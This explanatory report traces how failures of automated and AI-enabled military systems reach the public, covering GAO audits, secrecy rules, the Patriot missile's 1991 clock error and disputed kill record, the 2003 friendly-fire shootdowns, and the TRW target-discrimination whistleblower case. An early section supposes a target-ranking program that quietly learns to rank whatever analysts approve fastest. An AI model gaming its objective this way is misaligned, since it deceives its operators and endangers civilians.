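# How information about failed AI-enabled military systems reaches the public

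## How military failures become public knowledge

Armed forces use software to steer vehicles, sort intelligence and propose targets. A growing share of this software depends on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, or on autonomous control. When such a system fails, the people who run or test it usually notice first. The public finds out later, if at all, from an auditor, a hearing, a reporter or a bystander with a phone.

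Whether the public learns of a failure depends largely on what the error looks like. In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and while operators were trying to fix its software, a second one rammed it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained videos and spoke to a dozen people who knew the programme. Anyone who watched the footage could describe the collision, as The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) did.

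Suppose a program that ranks possible targets gives a high score to the wrong building. An analyst glances at the entry, an officer approves it, and the bomb lands where the crew aimed it, so there is no visible malfunction. People in the street know that a bomb destroyed the building and who was inside, but they can't know that a program put it near the top of a list. If the system kept a log, a stored record of its inputs, outputs and actions and of how people used it, the score may survive there, but this helps only if somebody reads the log.

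A failure, broadly, is any case in which a system does not do what its owners bought or used it to do, whatever the cause, as with the stalled boat. Misbehaviour is when an AI system runs without breaking down but does something its operators did not intend and would not approve. For example, the ranking program, trained on analysts' past decisions, might learn to put forward whichever buildings analysts approve fastest, whether or not they matter militarily, and still deliver its list on time. The wrongly ranked building could result from such misbehaviour or from an out-of-date map, which would be an ordinary failure, and an observer on the street could not tell which.

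### Secrecy, and the difference between Congress and the public

Classified information is material that the law restricts to people with security clearances because its disclosure could harm national security. In the United States, officials classify it under Executive Order 13526. Anyone who lawfully holds classified information and thinks it is wrongly marked may challenge the marking. Members of Congress may do so too, according to officials who spoke to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. In one case that GAO (2021) described, an appeals panel denied a member's challenge and referred the member to another board.

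Officials may not freely release controlled unclassified information, which can include technical data about a weapon. This restriction affects more audit reports than classification does. GAO (2025) found that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) checked 39 of GAO's draft reports in six months of 2024. Of these, 33 needed a review for sensitive material of this kind and six needed a review for classified material. The public version of a report may therefore contain less information. GAO (2022) removed whatever the department considered sensitive from the public version of its report on the Pentagon's AI strategy and activities.

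Officials can also inform Congress without informing the public. A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review certain weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever had to go through this review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. Since 2025 it has had to report waivers of the directive, with reasons, to the congressional defence committees. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study of military contracting from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recounts this history. It rightly says the new requirement provides some transparency, but the reports go to the committees rather than the public. The same study describes the military's inventories of its AI systems as secret. Other federal agencies submit a list of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt,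 as GAO noted in a review of generative AI in government.

### Official channels

GAO audits are among the most orderly channels by which information about a failure gets from those who know of it to the public. An audit begins when Congress mandates it, a committee asks for it, or the head of GAO decides on it alone. GAO's rules for dealing with agencies (2019) describe its right to a wide range of records, which it can enforce in court, and the Department of Defense's *DoDI 7650.01* (2009) tells Pentagon offices to give GAO access to every record not exempt from disclosure to it. The department has leverage at the end, when it usually gets 7 to 30 days to comment on the draft and decides, rather than GAO, what in the text is classified or sensitive. The member of Congress who asked for the work can then hold the report back for up to 30 more days. If the report stays classified, GAO generally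 publishes only an unclassified title.

Those reviews have grown slower. Between May and November 2024, the Pentagon took an average of 54 days to check a draft for sensitive material and 74 days to check one for classified material, against a deadline of 30. One review took 182 days. GAO calculated that the averages had risen by 58 and 138 percent, respectively, in two years, though the 138 percent figure is based on very few reports, so one slow review can change it considerably. The Pentagon blamed the number of offices that must agree and, above all, the time its senior leaders need. The problem seems to be delay more than refusal. The DoD Inspector General (2025) reported that GAO considered the Pentagon's handling of its requests effective and compliant, except where highly sensitive information was involved. The inspector general found that the Pentagon could answer those requests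 faster.

An inspector general audits and investigates a US department from within and reports to its head and to Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general can open an inquiry independently or after a complaint. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the Secretary of Defense may stop an audit that needs access to operational plans, intelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell the responsible committees, and the Secretary has another 30 to send them the reasons. Congress must therefore be told when the Secretary stops an audit, but the public may hear nothing.

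The Pentagon's inspector general relies partly on complaints, and in autumn 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed how the office handles them. His memo told the office to identify complainants instead of letting them stay anonymous, dismiss complaints judged "non-credible" and meet tighter deadlines, according to the Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*. Some officials welcomed the changes, according to Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025), because people in the services do use complaints to settle scores and delay promotions. Critics expect whistleblowers to keep quiet. The office has continued its work, and in June 2026 the DoD Inspector General's *Press Releases* (2026) announced legally required joint oversight of the American operation against Iran.

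The Pentagon test office, formally the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The law requires this work, so nobody has to complain first. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office approves the test designs and checks the results. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, 2025) that the press and Congress pick up the office's annual report, which gives the services a reason to test properly. A defense secretary can weaken this source of information by shrinking the office. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut from about 94 to 46 and its contractor support ended, to remove what he called redundant functions. Greg Zacharias, once the office's chief scientist, commented, "No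 testers, no failures." Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thought some scaling back might make sense.

Congress can also make a failure public in a hearing or an open letter. But committee leaders decide what to hold hearings on, and members depend on what the department tells them, much of which they are not allowed to repeat. Both the inspector general and a member of Congress disclosed problems with the Army's augmented-reality headset, which Microsoft was developing under a contract worth up to $22 billion. In 2022 the inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing it. In 2023 Representative Robert Wittman said in a hearing that most soldiers who tried it had reported at least one physical impairment. By then, the programme had cost around $1.5 billion, according to Toh and Ayoub.

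### Unofficial channels

Anyone may request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency that holds a record first decides whether to release it and may withhold classified material, and challenging a refusal can take years in court. A more basic limit is that requesters must know roughly what to ask for. *What is deep secrecy* (2010), published on Unredacted, a blog about such requests, pointed out how hard it is to request information that one does not know exists.

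Reporters for trade and general newspapers choose their own subjects. They have no right to see anything, so they rely on documents, contacts and people angry enough to call them. Officials seldom manage to stop a story, but they can make reporting harder. In October 2025 the Pentagon introduced rules that let it revoke press passes for lawful newsgathering, including asking sources questions, and nearly the entire Pentagon press corps handed in its badges, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026). A federal judge held the policy unconstitutional in March 2026. The department then required escorts for journalists in the building and changed its rule against soliciting information to prohibit "intentional inducement of unauthorized disclosure", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. In July an appeals court voted two to one to let the escort rule stand, as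 CBS News reported in *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026). Reporters can still phone sources, but these restrictions make chance conversations in the corridors less likely.

Many stories about military failures begin with a leak, when an insider passes on information without permission. Leakers can reveal only what they learned through their own jobs, and they risk being fired or prosecuted. Even so, the political scientist Sagar (2013) argued that the US executive has been "unable and unwilling" to stop leaks because of legal, technological and political constraints.

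Whistleblower lawsuits can also reveal failures, though more slowly. An employee who believes a contractor has cheated the government can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. The complaint stays sealed for at least 60 days, often much longer, while the Justice Department decides whether to join. After that, the court can compel documents and testimony, which a reporter cannot do. The government can still ask the judge to exclude evidence or dismiss the case to protect state secrets.

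Even without an insider, satellite images, phone videos, weapon fragments and survivors' accounts can establish that something was hit, and roughly when and with what. Governments can close off a site or press a satellite company to withhold images, but rarely forever. This evidence shows only the effect of a strike. A photograph of a crater cannot show whether the target came from an analyst, an old database or a ranking program.

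The drone boat cases suggest that public registers of AI incidents follow the press rather than provide a separate channel. The OECD's entry, *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), has the same date as the Reuters story. The AI Incident Database (2026) opened its entry on a support boat's June 2025 capsizing a year after it happened.

### How much do these channels miss?

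In *The Implausibility of Secrecy* (2014), the law professor Mark Fenster argues that very little of any size stays secret. Controlling information takes people, offices, computers and redactions that all have to work, and he argues that they regularly do not. He lists leaks, mistakes and open sources among the ways information gets out. One of his examples is the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance of communications inside the United States, which the Bush administration went to extraordinary lengths to hide. The *New York Times* published its outlines after three years. A failing weapons programme seems even harder to hide, since contractors, testers, troops and rival bidders each know part of the story.

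The opposing view is that the public sees only the failures that happened to leave witnesses or wreckage, so the known cases leave out the secrets that were kept. The best theory for this view comes from the legal scholar David Pozen. His *Deep Secrecy* (2010) distinguishes shallow secrets, where outsiders know that officials are withholding something, from deep ones, where outsiders do not suspect that there is anything to know. Depth is a matter of degree and depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. A handful of colleagues with the same training and loyalties will keep a secret better than a group that includes lawyers from another department.

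Fenster concedes that the state can protect some deep secrets but holds that many eventually come out. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kinds of failure are meant. His view looks right for a boat programme or a headset that costs a billion dollars. It is harder to apply to the misranked building, because every route he describes needs at least one person who knows, or a document whose meaning somebody recognises. An error that nobody noticed cannot become public in these ways. On the argument of the law professor Ashley Deeks in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, AI makes such errors more likely because users often cannot tell why a system recommended what it did, and classification then hides the decision from most of those who might ask. This makes the work of Congress, inspectors general and whistleblowers harder, though Deeks still wants to rely on them.

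Nobody can draw a sample of the failures that stayed hidden. The documented cases are also mostly American, because the United States publishes most, and Fenster himself makes no claim about other countries. Known cases can still show how narrowly each one came to light, if one asks the same four things of all of them:

- What was the lag, meaning the time between the failure and the first reliable public account of it? For the colliding boats it was about a month.
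- Who started the disclosure? An auditor with a mandate may be back next year. A disclosure that hung on one disgruntled engineer might easily not have happened.
- Did the public learn the cause? People can know for years that a strike hit the wrong place without learning whether software had any part in it.
- Did the government confirm it? Where officials stay silent, a true account and a mistaken one can circulate side by side, and outsiders may have no means of telling them apart.

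## Patriot missile software in the 1991 and 2003 wars

Raytheon's Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. It was automated, but it followed rules that programmers wrote by hand and did not learn from data. Officials described its record in the 1991 Gulf War as nearly perfect, until reporters, auditors and physicists corrected them in public. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Britain and the United States each published an explanation of why Patriots had fired on allied aircraft.

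### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot unit covering the area, Alpha Battery, did not fire at it. A year later, GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the system's computer kept time.

The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to run for only a few hours in one place. Scuds came in at about five times the speed of sound, and the batteries in Saudi Arabia generally did not move.

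When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then processed only the radar echoes from a limited area around that point, called the "range gate". An echo inside the gate confirmed that the object was a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer filtered out the Scud's echo.

The clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched the system on, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. To convert this count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, which it held in a register (a small working memory) of 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer cut off its endless digits (0.000110011…). In a short July 1992 article, *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, Robert Skeel calculated that the stored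 number was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), about one part in a million too small.

The error grew in proportion to the running time. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, it came to 360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.3433 seconds. A Scud moving at 2,000 metres a second, roughly the speed that GAO's figures imply, covers 687 metres in that time. GAO calculated the shift for several running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
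|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous operation. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. The computer predicts a missile's position using the time between two radar pulses, which it finds by subtracting one clock reading from the other. If both readings are short by almost the same amount, the errors cancel. Skeel made further inquiries and learned that programmers adapting the Patriot to faster missiles had added a more accurate way of converting the time, but had not inserted it in all of the approximately half a dozen places in the program that needed it.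 This partial repair made an old and fairly harmless rounding error dangerous, because the computer was now subtracting a shortened time from an accurate one, which left the whole third of a second in the result.

The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders left theirs off because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. GAO found that the project office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, but did not use the Israeli data to work out when tracking would fail. The calculation would have been easy, since a shift of 20 percent in eight hours reaches 50 percent, the point at which tracking fails, in 20 hours.

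On 21 February the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that new software was on its way. It did not define "very long" because officials presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to cause the shift. Restarting the system, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

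The Army publicly described the results of its investigation on 5 June, 100 days after the attack. It identified a software fault as the most likely cause but did not mention that a brief restart might have prevented the failure. The Associated Press learned about the restart from internal Army reports it had requested under the Freedom of Information Act, and The Seattle Times carried its story in August as *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). According to the same documents, a tape with the new software had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack, but Alpha Battery did not have it. The story also reported that the technicians had sent no alert to crews, but GAO later found the message of 21 February.

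The chairman of a House science subcommittee had meanwhile asked for an audit. GAO's staff examined the relevant program code and repeated the key calculations for the Army's correction. At the subcommittee's request, they discussed the facts with officials instead of sending the Pentagon a draft for comment, which avoided the kind of long review that now delays GAO's work. GAO released the report on 27 February 1992, a year and two days after the attack. The Army had admitted the basic cause much earlier, but only a records request and an audit established how much its staff had known before the attack.

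### How many Scuds did the Patriot stop?

During the war, the failure at Dhahran looked rare. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, put the Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* Shortly after the war, the Army claimed 45 out of 47. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by six physicists, reports that the Army then lowered its claimed success rate from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992.

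The crews had good reason to believe they were hitting their targets. A Patriot missile explodes near its target and sprays it with fragments, so both a hit and a miss produce a flash in the sky. The computer recorded a "probable kill" whenever the missile detonated about where the target should have been, even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to be effective. Iraq's modified Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, and the Patriot could not reliably tell a warhead from debris. The same difficulty later led to a whistleblower case over another missile-defence sensor. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, at least 45 percent of the Patriots launched were fired at debris or false targets.

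Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the public dispute in the winter of 1991–92 with an article based on Israeli press reports of casualties and damage. Damage on the ground had been greater after the Patriots arrived in Israel than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96 percent success rate.

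Postol then turned to the footage that television crews had shot, often from their hotels. He and his colleague George Lewis explained their method a year after the hearing in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993). News cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and at a typical interception height a Scud moved about 70 metres from one frame to the next. The fireball of an exploding Patriot stayed almost still. On the first frame that showed a fireball, Lewis and Postol measured the distance on the screen between its centre and the Scud, then divided it by the distance the Scud moved on the screen in one frame. This ratio let them judge a miss without knowing the camera's lens or location.

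Lewis and Postol counted a clear miss if the ratio was about three or more. For one Patriot over Riyadh on 26 January 1991, it was about nine. Assuming the Patriot exploded in or near the Scud's wake, it missed by roughly 9 × 70 = 630 metres. It had to come within about 10 metres to do damage. Lewis and Postol analysed 33 interception attempts in detail and found no clear case of a destroyed warhead in any of their footage.

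The Army and Raytheon maintained that news videos could not be used to judge the outcome of an engagement. At a House hearing in April 1992, the physicist Peter Zimmerman presented charts and tapes that Raytheon had prepared. He argued that because a Scud travels so far between video frames, even a perfect interception would look on television as if the Patriot had exploded behind the Scud. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, thought damage on the ground was better evidence. Dozens of Scuds had come down in inhabited areas without causing the devastation he would have expected, so he concluded that something must have stopped them.

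GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports further objections from Army, industry and university experts. They said that test ranges use faster cameras, which record 120 to 250 frames a second, that a single camera gives no depth, and that someone might have spliced together tapes of different engagements. They also cited a daytime photograph of a Patriot test that showed a burst about 10 metres across, whereas Postol estimated that the fireballs on the tapes were more than 100 metres across. GAO accepted that the tapes could not settle how many Scuds the Patriots had hit, but it did no technical review of the tapes itself.

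Sullivan and colleagues examined each of these arguments and rejected most of them. Zimmerman was right that the frame rate makes a close interception hard to judge, but an uncertainty of one frame cannot explain a gap of nine frames. The unexpected size of the fireballs did not matter, because Postol and Lewis counted every overlap between a fireball and a Scud as a possible hit and used other evidence to judge whether it was one.

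Zimmerman had also suggested that the bright object in the lead might be part of the missile's body rather than the warhead. The physicists replied that it reached the ground in about ten seconds, as a warhead would, whereas an empty fuel tank would have taken 25 to 50 seconds. One of the six still had reservations about whether the object was the warhead. None of them had made their own measurements from the tapes.

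Still, the two sides' counts could not both be right. The Army recorded 18 failures among about 44 engagements in the whole war. Postol and Lewis eventually counted at least 26 failures among only the engagements for which they had footage. Even if the Patriot succeeded in every engagement without footage, that is at least eight more failures than the Army recorded. The tapes are good evidence that many Patriots missed by a wide margin, but weaker evidence about the few Scuds that passed through a fireball.

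The Army's own evidence also had problems, which came out at the hearing held by a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations on 7 April 1992. The subcommittee's investigators, GAO and the Congressional Research Service had seen classified Army material that Postol could not. GAO's witness, Davis (1992), testified in *Operation Desert Storm* that the Army's estimate of about 70 percent did not follow from the two documents it was based on.

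One was a spreadsheet that drew on telephone calls to units in the Gulf, Army staff and the project office. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles. The officer responsible said he had only wanted to keep himself and his colleagues up to date and had never meant it as an analysis of performance.

The other document was a draft study of ground damage, based on one engineer's 24 days of work in Saudi Arabia. He covered about a third of the Saudi engagements and reached the impact sites days or weeks after the attacks, often after someone had filled in the craters. The study assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless there was ground damage, although some units had never looked for any. One photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead showed a fuel tank.

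In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, Steven Hildreth (1992) of the Congressional Research Service objected that the Army's scoring system left no room for uncertainty. According to Time, he told the hearing that the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only one destroyed warhead. The Israeli analyst Reuven Pedatzur testified that Israeli officers also credited the Patriot with destroying one, and perhaps partly damaging two more.

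In response, Major General Jay Garner lowered the Army's claimed success rates from more than 80 percent to 70 percent in Saudi Arabia, and from 50 percent to 40 percent in Israel. The Army now had high confidence that Patriots had destroyed 25 percent of the warheads, and still called the result "a miracle performance". It had redone its analysis after the subcommittee's staff began investigating, so the inquiry had some effect before anyone testified. But the Army gave the subcommittee the supporting documents only after the hearing, when members could no longer question Garner about them in public.

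The dispute continued after the hearing. John Conyers, chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, asked Postol and Lewis to assess an Army study of the videos, while Frank Horton, the committee's senior minority member, asked GAO to assess Postol. The committee concluded that officials and Raytheon had misled the public and Congress, though many of them, including the president, had probably not known that their claims were false. It also reported that nine officials from the Patriot office and related Army offices had carried out the Army's evaluation with staff from Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for analysis.

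GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) examined the engagements in which the Army was most confident of success. It found strong evidence of a kill, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, in about 9 percent of all engagements, or roughly four out of 44. Another 16 percent had weaker support, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close.

GAO concluded that nobody could know the Patriot's success rate with any precision, because the Army had not collected performance data. Patriots may have destroyed warheads beyond the 9 percent without leaving proof. American commanders had not turned on the recorders, which would have preserved much better evidence. People still often quote the 9 percent as the Patriot's success rate. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), for instance, reported that GAO had concluded that Patriots destroyed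 only 9 percent of the Scuds they tried to engage.

In 1994 the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, offered to compare the videos with the Army's classified data. The Pentagon replied that another independent review would add little. When Sullivan and colleagues published their paper in 1999, the Army's scores for individual engagements were still classified and the official success rate was still 59 percent. In January 2001 the departing defense secretary, William Cohen, said, "The Patriot didn't work," according to Slate.

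### The aircraft shot down in 2003

In the 2003 invasion, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down two allied aircraft. On 22 March, a US Army battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) recounted. Nobody could hide these losses for long, but their causes took much longer to emerge. At first, the British and Americans blamed each other for the loss of the Tornado, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004).

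The British published their findings first. On 14 May 2004, almost 14 months after the Tornado was lost, junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament what a Royal Air Force board of inquiry had found. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and fired under its self-defence rules. The Tornado's identification device, which answers an electronic query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the board suspected a power failure and that the device had seemed normal to the crew.

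The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a six-page summary of the inquiry, also explained the software's part. The Patriot classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered the identification query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land with no working identification device met them, so the software classified it as a missile without any malfunction. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also criticised the battery's training, firing doctrine and rules of engagement.

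The American account came from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the defense secretary. Its Patriot task force was assigned to find the causes of all the friendly-fire incidents. In January 2005, the board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005) listed the task force's final report as awaiting approval for release. The Pentagon classified the report but released a summary (Defense Science Board, 2005) about 22 months after the shootings.

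According to SpaceNews, the board found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also found that identification systems had performed poorly and that the military had failed to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The board covered a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which then bombed the Patriot's radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that the board still judged the Patriot a "substantial success".

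The British summary better explains a particular shooting, because it shows how a failed device, a broad software rule and a poorly prepared crew together led to the loss of one aircraft. Britain was also explaining how an ally's weapon had killed its own airmen, which probably made it easier to be specific about that weapon's faults. The American summary covered weaknesses of the system as a whole, but it was franker about how long the military had known of them. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as writing that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that the board could not understand why nobody had found the resolve to fix it properly.

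## The whistleblower case over missile-defence target recognition

In 1996 Nira Schwartz, an engineer at the contractor TRW, said that the company's missile-defence software could not reliably tell warheads from decoys in space. Outsiders had nothing like the television footage that had helped physicists challenge the Patriot missile's record. The Justice Department, the FBI, Congress and MIT all became involved in the dispute, but even GAO's auditors could not say whether the software had worked.

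### How the software picked a target

The Pentagon wanted an interceptor that would release a "kill vehicle", a small craft that steers itself into an incoming warhead above the atmosphere. An enemy could release balloons and other decoys along with the warhead, and in space a light balloon flies as fast as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. The kill vehicle therefore carried an infrared sensor that measured the heat radiation from each object, and TRW's software had to identify the warhead from these measurements.

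GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a review of Schwartz's allegations, describes how the system tried to identify the warhead. The sensor watched the objects for tens of seconds and recorded a signal from each. The software extracted several features from each signal and compared them with reference data, the features that TRW had predicted by simulation for each type of object. It then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. In a real attack, the kill vehicle would steer towards the top-ranked object.

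Testers can make a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, look better than it is by choosing which data to count. AFP (2000) reported that Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had disputed the Patriot's record, compared this to throwing dice. Two dice show a double one about once in 36 throws, but if someone discards all the other throws, only double ones remain.

Testers can also adjust the expected values after a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference data give a warhead a brightness of 10 and a balloon a brightness of 6. In flight the warhead measures 7 and the balloon 9, so the software identifies the balloon as the warhead. Engineers then discover that the sensor was too warm, calculate that at that temperature it would read 7 for the warhead and 9 for the balloon, and replace the reference values with those. The software now picks the warhead from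 the same measurements. The correction may be physically correct, but nobody could make it while a missile was on its way. Subrata Ghoshroy, the lead technical analyst on GAO's review, wrote to Congress that anyone who can change the template of expected values after a test can match it to virtually any data (Ghoshroy, 2005).

### From an internal complaint to the press

TRW hired Schwartz in September 1995. She helped evaluate a planned addition to the software, the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity, such as an object's position, from a stream of measurements. TRW hoped to use one to extract further features. In February 1996 Schwartz told the company that the filter had failed to extract them for various objects an enemy might deploy. She demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon and Rockwell, the contractor above it. "If you will not notify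 the U.S. government, then I will," she wrote, according to Salon (2002). TRW fired her in March.

In April Schwartz sued TRW under the False Claims Act. Someone who wins such a suit on the government's behalf may share in the money recovered. If the Justice Department joins the suit, it takes over most of the work. According to the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, Schwartz said TRW had certified that its programs would pick out the warhead more than 95 percent of the time, when the true figure was 5 to 15 percent. TRW denied her charges.

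The early evidence on the filter was mixed. TRW dropped it in October 1996, saying it needed more speed and memory than the onboard computer had. A month later Nichols Research, a company that advised the Pentagon's project office, reported that the filter was unlikely to improve the software, because it needed a lot of advance knowledge about a signal and was sensitive to noise. But Nichols had built its own version from documents, because the competition for the contract limited its contact with TRW. In 1998, after talking to TRW's engineers, Nichols added some preliminary filters it had left out, and the new version performed well against simple threats, though the Nichols engineers told GAO they did not fully understand why.

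By then the dispute was mainly about a flight test. On 24 June 1997 a rocket carried the sensor past a mock warhead and eight decoys, which it was not meant to hit. Boeing, which had taken over part of Rockwell, processed the signals, and TRW later ran its software on them on the ground. In two reports that August, the companies told the Pentagon that the software had picked out the mock warhead. Schwartz examined both reports for the Justice Department, found discrepancies between them and added the test to her suit.

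Criminal investigators from the Pentagon inspector general's office looked into the case for the Justice Department. Nichols meanwhile tested the main software on 48 simulated attacks, without using the flight data, and it met Boeing's requirement in 45. But the attacks were simple, and Nichols gave the software perfect knowledge of what each object would look like. The lead investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the Pentagon asked a standing advisory group, the Phase One Engineering Team, for another review. Its five scientists came from government-funded research centres, two of them from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

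In January 1999 the team reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, and that its own results matched TRW's. It also called the software fragile because the software was unlikely to work if the objects did not look as expected. The team checked TRW's result using about a third of the collected signals, which Boeing and TRW had already processed, and expected values from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. If TRW had chosen the wrong signals or expected values, the team would largely have repeated the mistake. A team member told GAO that using the companies' data was appropriate because Schwartz had not alleged that anyone tampered with the raw data or used inappropriate reference data. But Ghoshroy writes that Schwartz had alleged a change in the reference data between the two August reports.

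The Justice Department decided in March 1999 not to join the suit. It relied mainly on the two technical reviews, but also asked the Army command that managed the contract about the companies' bills. The command replied that the bills were not false claims, because such a research contract required only the contractor's "best efforts". On that view, poor software would not by itself make a bill fraudulent. Schwartz continued the suit alone, although Army lawyers told GAO that fewer than 10 percent of such suits succeed without the Justice Department.

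The *New York Times* published her story on 7 March 2000, four years after her internal complaint and more than two and a half years after the flight test. AFP's *Fired Engineer Says TRW Faked Anti-Missile Test Results* (2000) reported the story the same day. Postol then analysed the test himself and wrote to the White House in May, alleging that the contractors had tampered with the data and that officials had cut the number of decoys in later tests to hide the sensor's weakness. The FBI closed an inquiry in February 2001, calling the matter "a scientific dispute", according to an article in the Congressional Record that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) republished.

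### What GAO found, and what it did not judge

Representative Howard Berman and Senator Charles Grassley asked GAO to examine Schwartz's allegations, and Representative Edward Markey asked it to examine Postol's. GAO began work in August 2000, and the programme office took about four months to hand over key documents. GAO released both reports on 4 March 2002.

GAO reported that the sensor did not cool properly during the flight test and that its power supply was noisy. The sensor detected objects that were not there, at more than 200 times the rate Boeing's requirement allowed. Experts whom GAO hired at Utah State University thought that the power supply had caused most of these false alarms and that the heat had not severely degraded the sensor. GAO also reported that the automatic tracking software was not ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand.

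TRW had also based its claim of success on only about a third of the signals. The companies first put this in writing in April 1998, after questions from the project office, Nichols and the criminal investigators. They said they had left out most of the early signals because the sensor's temperature was fluctuating, which interrupted the data and would have made the software start again.

Schwartz alleged that TRW had left out the last few seconds of data because the software chose a decoy during that time. The expert team said that objects had begun to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that TRW had stopped its analysis several seconds before that. Boeing said the signals had blurred as the sensor flew past, but GAO could not confirm that this applied to all the omitted data. When the companies added a few more seconds to their analysis in April 1998, a decoy rose in the ranking, though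 the mock warhead stayed at the top. GAO could not determine whether any further usable data would have put another object first.

The companies had already told Pentagon representatives about the rising decoy in December 1997. Their charts showed that TRW had since changed the model that produced the reference data, and that the software then gave the mock warhead more weight and selected it. They presented this as a repair for the next flight, which is ordinary engineering. But TRW made the change knowing which object was the mock warhead, so the new result can't show that the software would have chosen correctly the first time.

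GAO examined whether the companies had told the project office about the test's main results and limitations. It concluded that they had, when their reports were taken together, but criticised their use of undefined words such as "success" and "excellent". Project officials also said the companies had explained all the problems orally in late August 1997, but neither side could produce a record of this. GAO did not rerun the software and wrote that it "cannot attest to the accuracy of TRW's discrimination claims". The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that GAO had found no fraud, which is true only in the sense that GAO did not rule on fraud.

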